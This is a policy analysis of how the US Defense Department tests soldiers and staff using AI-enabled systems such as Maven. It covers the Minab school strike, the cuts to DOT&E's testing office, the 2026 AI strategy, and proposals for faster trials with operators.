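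The chapter on current practice in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) shows where testing had advanced. One developer working on Project Maven, the Pentagon program that began applying AI to military imagery, had cut the time needed to evaluate a model from months to hours. Its tool ran each new model on data the model's vendor had never seen. But the committee found that such tools checked a model's accuracy "in isolation", were mostly for computer vision, and didn't yet cover the whole system.

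Fast model tests are valuable, but a model can change many times between trials with crews. If a developer releases a new version every week and a unit is available for trials once a year, about 50 versions will pass the model test between trials. The committee agreed with DOT&E that testers should run a small operational test on every substantive update to a mission-critical or safety-critical system before fielding. It suggested that they could use a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the real system. That would be quick, but testers would learn about operators only if real operators took part.

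The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) recommended that the Air Force appoint a senior "champion" for AI testing with extensive experience in human-systems integration (HSI). In its summary, the committee also listed HSI among the priorities for the department's leaders.

Guidance has improved a lot since then, thanks to the CDAO's frameworks, the Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing and DOT&E's manual, which O'Toole called "an initial starting point". It is less clear whether practice in the Air Force has changed as much, or whether the department ever appointed its champion. Tests of Collaborative Combat Aircraft with fighter pilots could help show whether practice has changed, but the Air Force doesn't seem to have published results on the pilots' workload or reliance.

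### Maven and its users

Maven Smart System, from the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources and helps military staffs find and choose targets. Soldiers were involved from early on. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System* traces its development to late 2020, when the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first used it with a Marine force in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. More Scarlet Dragon exercises followed, and US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, later adopted the system.

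Developers can learn a lot from years of exercises with a real corps, which is a better start than most programs get. Whether the exercises count as operator testing depends on what someone recorded. For instance, an exercise could show that a staff processed twice as many targets with the software, but it wouldn't show how many wrong targets the staff approved unless the organizers had planted some. Scarlet Dragon's organizers may have done so, but there seems to be no public official report on the accuracy or workload of Maven's users, or on how much they rely on it.

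Official reviews have covered questions other than operator testing. The National Academies committee learned about tests of Maven's models, and noted that the Air Force had added Maven's capabilities to an existing intelligence system after fielding, outside the usual acquisition process. The inspector general reviewed Project Maven's contracts to determine whether officials had followed the rules for monitoring contractors, MeriTalk reported, but even full compliance would not show whether analysts notice wrong labels.

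| Program | Who operated it | What testers measured | What they found | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVAS 1.0 headset, 2022 | An infantry company | Mission success, shooting, acceptance, symptoms, reliability | The company did better with its usual equipment | Hit rates; mental workload |
| MQ-25 tanker, flights in 2019–2021 | Boeing, from its own ground station | Flights of a prototype | Inadequate basis for a production decision | Any operational test with Navy pilots |
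| Launched effects, 2024 | A vendor-led team | Launch, new tasks in flight, landing | Limited capability | Results of the demonstration planned for 2026 |
| Marine Corps uncrewed vessel, fiscal 2023 | Not public | Navigation, firing at simulated targets | Reached patrol areas and maneuvered safely | Classified observations, which may cover operators |
| Navy Overlord vessels, 2023 | Software, with safety personnel on board | Interventions, among other things | Personnel disabled the vessels 13 times | How remote operators would have done |
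| Maven Smart System, since 2020 | Military staffs in exercises | Model accuracy, under Project Maven; measures of staffs not public | Much faster evaluation of models | Official results for staffs and software together |

Of the six cases, only the IVAS trial has a public finding on operators and equipment together, and none has a public measure of workload. The table can't show how often programs across the Pentagon test operators, because it covers prominent cases and most Pentagon AI projects are much less visible.

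### The strike on a school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26 and does not appear to have done so by early December.

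The explanations in the press could all be true, but they would call for different remedies. If a database still listed a building as military years after its use had changed, software could display the record correctly and still lead staff to the wrong conclusion. A test could reveal this weakness by including old records and checking whether staff looked at their dates. If someone did notice a problem and raised it, the failure came later, in how the warning reached commanders or what they did with it. A test that ended when an analyst approved a target would miss this later failure.

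Over-reliance is the hardest of the three to establish. An investigator would have to know what the software showed, what checks the staff skipped because of it, and whether those checks would have revealed the school. The pace of the strikes doesn't settle the question, because it doesn't show how much time staff had to review each target. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but if 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets long before the war.

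Maven reportedly used Anthropic's language model, Claude, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web. If a language model did help with the strike, the operator measures in Manual 5000.101 wouldn't have covered that part of the system, because the manual excludes generative AI.

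The lack of published user tests does not show that poor testing caused the strike. The military may have tested Maven's users thoroughly and kept the results secret, and well-tested staff can still make a terrible mistake when working from an inaccurate record. The missing information also makes it impossible to rule out a problem with the software or with how people used it. The Pentagon's findings could help narrow down the cause if they include when anyone last checked the record of the building, what the staff saw on their screens and who received the warnings.

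### Weapons that pass senior review

Senior review should produce some of the best evidence about operators, because officials must verify a demonstration of human judgment before a weapon is fielded. But little about these reviews is public. In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed a senior review, and no public statement seems to have updated that since. No approval or rejection of a particular weapon seems to be public either.

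Perhaps the exemptions have covered every weapon so far. In that case, top officials may never have had to check whether a crew can exercise judgment over an autonomous weapon. Or some weapons may have passed review in secret, and records of demonstrations with crews may be classified. The deputy secretary may also have waived reviews for urgent needs. These possibilities have very different implications for how well the directive works, and outsiders can't tell them apart.

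DOT&E's articles on the two most relevant programs don't mention senior review. The launched effects program probably doesn't need that review yet, since DOT&E describes it as non-lethal. The Marine Corps boat carried munitions, but its control interface launched them against "designated maritime targets". That wording suggests a person chose the targets, which would make the weapon semi-autonomous and exempt from the review.

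The Pentagon could clear up much of this uncertainty without naming any weapons by publishing the number of reviews, approvals and waivers each year. If the numbers were all zero, Congress would at least know that the requirement to demonstrate human judgment had not yet applied to any weapon.

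## Who enforces the guidance, and the pressure to field quickly

A program manager who is short of time can leave trials with operators out of a test plan. Whether the omission stands depends on who has to approve the plan and whether anyone outside the program finds out.

### The levers and where they stop

Suppose an Army program buys software that helps soldiers guard a base by sorting radar tracks into drones and birds. A guard then decides whether to jam or shoot down a drone. The program manager wants to test the software on recorded tracks and skip the trial with guards.

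If the program is on the oversight list, DOT&E can refuse to approve the test strategy, and operational testing can't start without that approval. This power is probably the best way to improve operator testing, because DOT&E can ask for more guard teams or a few planted errors before anyone has booked the range. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly.

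When a program isn't on DOT&E's oversight list, the service's own test agency decides how much testing to require, and LaPlante doubted that the Air Force's agency has the clout to get problems fixed. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only about one in seven programs on the fast-track "middle-tier" route, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programs, told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid some operational testing. The law doesn't explicitly include middle-tier programs in DOT&E's mandate, and GAO has asked whether it should.

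DOT&E's reports to Congress can't stop a purchase, but as LaPlante put it, "the press picks it up, Congress pays attention to it". A manager who expects a bad report therefore has a reason to run the trial, though a weaker one if few people can read the report. DOT&E had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website by July 31, 2026, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross that Senator Warren's office (2026) released. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, also reported the removal.

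The two lawmakers argue that Congress always intended the public to see these reports. The passage they quote from the law requires only that, when a report is classified or controlled, the director also give Congress a version that is neither. The Pentagon could arguably comply without posting anything, leaving publication to members of Congress.

The official who approves production can also insist on seeing results from crews before deciding. But that official is usually under pressure to deliver equipment and may decide without those results, as happened with the IVAS headset.

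Senior review is stricter on paper, but it wouldn't apply to the guards' software because a person chooses each target. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for weapons that do need it.

Congress can also withhold money from a program until its operators have tried the system. But legislators first have to know that the trial hasn't happened, and they would normally learn this from DOT&E.

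### The order to shrink DOT&E

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), gave the office seven days to send layoff notices and ended its contractor support within the same week. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

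The office has since regained some of the civilian positions. The figures below come from an appendix to GAO's June 2026 report, except the totals, which are sums of the rows.

| Authorized civilian positions | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
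| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other counts of the office's staff before the cut are hard to reconcile with this one. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites a GAO count of 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defense official's count of 94 staff, including 82 civilians. The initial cut in civilians was therefore between 63 and 76 percent, depending on the starting figure.

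DOT&E's oversight list has shrunk, but not enough to make up for the lost positions. The office went from about two programs per civilian position (265 programs and 126 positions) to almost four (173 programs and 45 positions). If the starting figure is the table's 89 positions, the earlier ratio was about three to one. Action officers told GAO that they had more programs to follow, programs in fields they didn't know well, or both.

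Some programs left the list because they had finished testing or ended, not because DOT&E was short of staff. Others were still active when DOT&E dropped them, including the XM7, the Army's new rifle, according to POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*. The Army can still test the rifle itself, but DOT&E no longer has to approve how it does so.

The order also left DOT&E with one member of the Senior Executive Service, the government's top civilian grade. Its deputy directors used to hold that grade, which put them roughly level with a two-star general when they argued with a service about a test. Military Times reports that lower-ranking action officers took on the deputies' work in addition to their own, and that the director wants to turn those roles into senior supervisory posts. An action officer may find it harder than a deputy director did to persuade a general to allow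 three more days with the guard teams.

### Effects on AI testing

GAO's published figures don't separate AI programs from others, so they give only indirect evidence about AI testing. DOT&E abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, whose responsibilities suggest that it dealt with AI. That loss may help explain why DOT&E still hasn't published its promised guidebook on testing AI. The land warfare staff, which presumably covers systems like a gunner's target recognizer, had only five of its 19 positions in January 2026, while the cyber program had nine of ten.

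The end of contractor support probably did more direct harm to operator testing. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) received notice that the Pentagon was ending all its tasks for DOT&E. IDA researchers had developed the TOAST trust questionnaire and prepared DOT&E's briefing on measures for human-machine teams. IDA also manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Action officers lost access to it for about two months, so any who wanted to compare new crews with those in an earlier trial would have had to wait.

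Hegseth's order let DOT&E ask for contractors again after 60 days. Congress went further in section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, which requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director's duties and for contracts with research centers like IDA. According to the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the operational testing account received $348.7 million in fiscal 2025 and $336.1 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the department requested $112.4 million.

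Warren and Norcross argue that the department isn't meeting section 904's requirements. As of May 2026, the department had not given Congress a justification for the reorganization or a required analysis of its effects, though it could argue that a smaller office needs less money. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would give DOT&E more to do by requiring it to ensure that autonomous systems work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adaptive enemies, the Arms Control Association reports.

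### The CDAO's new place and purpose

The CDAO never had the power to approve test plans, so its influence depended on its expertise and its access to senior officials. In August 2025 it stopped reporting to the deputy secretary and began reporting to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, who led the CDAO's main predecessor, thought the move signaled to the military that AI wasn't a priority. But Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had freed the office to deliver capabilities faster.

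Both were talking about AI in general. For testing, one clear advantage of the move is that one official could now turn the CDAO's thirteen concepts from advice into a requirement. The under secretary's office also sets policy for developmental testing and produced the guidebook that repeats those concepts.

It is less clear what happened to the CDAO's own testers. A February 2025 CDAO organization chart (CDAO, 2025) included a deputy for acquisition and assurance, whose branch probably included testing staff. The acting deputy and other senior staff had left by that spring, according to DefenseScoop's *CDAO’s future uncertain as slew of top leaders and tech staffers depart*. DefenseScoop also reported, based on budget papers, that the post of chief technology officer later disappeared. No public count shows how many people still work on testing, or whether any specialize in human factors.

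The CDAO now describes its mission as accelerating the adoption of AI. Its *Organization* web page lists speed, focus and trust as its approach. Under trust, the office promises secure systems and people as "the ultimate decision-makers", but the page doesn't mention testing whether those people make good decisions with the software.

### The January 2026 AI strategy

Hegseth signed a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026, one of three coordinated memoranda of that date, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), an alert for contractors from the law firm Holland & Knight. In the strategy, the Department of War (2026) accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". In a speech three days later, he said the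 department would treat barriers in testing as "operational risks", according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The strategy requires the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board can't waive operational testing with typical military users where the law requires it. But neither Directive 3000.09 nor the DOT&E manual that lists eight things to evaluate about people and machines is a statute. On a plain reading, the board could let a program put soldiers in a field trial and record only hits and misses. It is unclear whether the board has waived any test rule, or whether DOT&E could object if the board tried to.

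This also weakens the advantage of the CDAO's move. The under secretary who could make operator testing a firm requirement for AI is also responsible for the CDAO's fastest projects, and has a board that can waive such requirements when those projects run late.

The strategy does involve operators. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", with AI in operators' hands and feedback "within days not years". He also directed the CDAO to set criteria for robust experiments. Those criteria could include measures of operators' understanding and reliance, but the strategy doesn't require such measures.

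It does require measures of how much people use each system and how it affects missions, and these measures will largely determine which projects get more money. Usage is a poor guide to whether operators rely on a system sensibly. Suppose the guards at one base leave their drone-detection software on all the time and accept every label. At another base, the guards have learned that the software confuses birds with drones in heavy rain, so they switch it off then. The first base would have the higher usage figure, even though its guards rely on the software less sensibly. A measure of mission impact could correct this, but only if someone counts the drones the guards miss.

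The CDAO already publishes figures of this kind. It reports that GenAI.mil, the department's platform for generative AI, has reached 1 million users and nearly 40 million prompts, an average of about 40 per user. Those figures show that people want the tools, but they don't measure how often someone passed on a wrong answer.

The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. Staff officers who have just learned where one model tends to invent facts may find that the next model fails somewhere else.

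### Drones and the new command

The CDAO's Swarm Forge project, with US Special Operations Command, took new drone capabilities from development to fielded use "with trained operators" in 90 days. Training operators is necessary, but it isn't the same as testing them. Ninety days is long enough to include a week of trials with planted failures, but the CDAO's short description doesn't show whether any took place. Another CDAO project, Agent Network, is due to deploy its first targeting agents with US Indo-Pacific Command within a year of starting. If those agents run on language models, DOT&E's manual on AI won't cover them.

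Hegseth has also reorganized the management of uncrewed systems. In a memo, he created a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive uncrewed systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to put the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

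A November 30 memo gives the new command until October 1, 2027, to reach an initial capability. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports deadlines for nominating a commander, consulting Congress and directing the services on robotics career fields, but none for testing with operators. The command hasn't been set up yet and needs legislation, so testing rules could still come. The career fields might make it easier for testers to recruit typical drone operators, because operating drones would be a recognized job.

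In another memo, on November 5, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The urgency is understandable, since unauthorized drones have repeatedly flown over US bases. But if a tester asked for two more weeks with the guard teams, officials might have to record that as a delay. Vincent reports no similar requirement to record cases where guards misunderstand the equipment they are given.

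### What the two sides can show

Supporters of the cuts say DOT&E repeats work the services already do. In 2025 the Pentagon said its order "eliminates redundancy" and places more trust in the services and combatant commands. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall valued DOT&E's work on test strategies and its reputation in Congress as an honest broker, but he also called the office burdensome and thought scaling it back might make sense.

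The work of DOT&E and the service's test agency certainly overlaps somewhat, since both analyze the same data. Whether that is wasteful depends on how often the second analysis changes the result, and the Pentagon hasn't published the internal review that supposedly settled this. The savings may also fall short of the $300 million Hegseth promised. Even if Congress approved the low request for fiscal 2027, the testing account would be only about $236 million below its 2025 level, though some savings could appear in other accounts.

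The broader argument for speed is that waiting is also risky. Hegseth said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." If drones are flying over a base now, mediocre software may be better than none. A December 2025 GAO report gives this argument some support, finding that the Pentagon's test policies don't consistently reflect the practices that get products to users quickly. However, GAO didn't recommend less testing. It recommended involving testers earlier, testing repeatedly and getting ongoing input from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it hadn't addressed any of them, according to Warren and Norcross.

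Developers learn different things from early fielding with feedback than from a test. Months of real use would show whether guards get bored, what they do in a storm, and whether they switch the software off, all of which a one-week trial can easily miss. But feedback only includes what operators notice. Suppose that in a month the software labels 20 birds as drones and 10 drones as birds. The guards will complain about the false alarms, because each one sends someone to look, but they may never find out about the missed drones. If the developers respond by making the software less sensitive, the complaints will stop and the software will miss more drones.

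The best argument for structured trials before fielding is that testers fly the drones themselves, so they know how many the guards missed. Misplaced reliance can also be discovered in the field, when investigators examine an accident or a second sensor reveals missed drones. But by then operators have already made the errors, and the people under attack have suffered the consequences.

The critics' evidence of harm from the cuts is limited. GAO documented the loss of staff, data and expertise, but its finding about hidden shortfalls in new weapons is a warning, based largely on interviews with action officers, who know the work best but also have an interest in a larger office. GAO didn't report a confirmed case of a fielded system with a problem that DOT&E would have caught. Such a case is unlikely to surface soon, because DOT&E can't report problems in programs it no longer examines. Greg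 Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, predicted that the office would "unquestionably fail" at its mission, but it has continued to evaluate systems and approve test plans.

### Making tests with operators faster

Some proposals would shorten tests without dropping the operators. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends placing operators with developers early, when changes are easier to make. A guard who sits with the programmers for a week could tell them that nobody looks at the corner of the screen where the warning appears. GAO's recommendations on user input are similar. But a guard who has spent months with the developers is no longer a typical user, so the final test needs other people.

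CNAS also wants program offices to keep revising their measures with testers and operators, because technical scores may not match how a system performs in the field. This seems right, as long as the program keeps at least one measure fixed, such as the share of planted errors that crews catch. Otherwise nobody can tell whether scores changed because crews improved or because the measures changed.

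Two other CNAS proposals would mainly save money and range time. The first would give programs and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each doesn't build its own. A House subcommittee's draft for the fiscal 2027 defense bill would do something similar for physical sites, with regional test hubs and a shared register of test facilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee. The second CNAS proposal would adapt safety rules to uncrewed systems. Because no pilot is at risk when an uncrewed aircraft crashes on a closed range, testers could allow more risky flights and let remote operators face more real failures. That reasoning doesn't apply to trials where soldiers stand near an armed robot.

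CNAS would also require contractors to disclose which parts of a system use AI, to prevent "hidden AI" that testers and users don't know about. Disclosure could save time as well, because testers can't plant a realistic error in a component they don't know exists.

These are recommendations, and no Pentagon program seems to have published a comparison of how long its tests took with and without them. A small trial could probably keep up with monthly model updates. Twenty staff officers could each spend an afternoon checking ten short documents, each containing one invented fact. If they caught 160 of the 200 errors with the old model but only 120 with the new one, the drop would be unlikely to be due to chance, and the program would know about it before the update reached everyone else. Each month's trial would need new documents and officers who hadn't practiced the task during the previous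 month.
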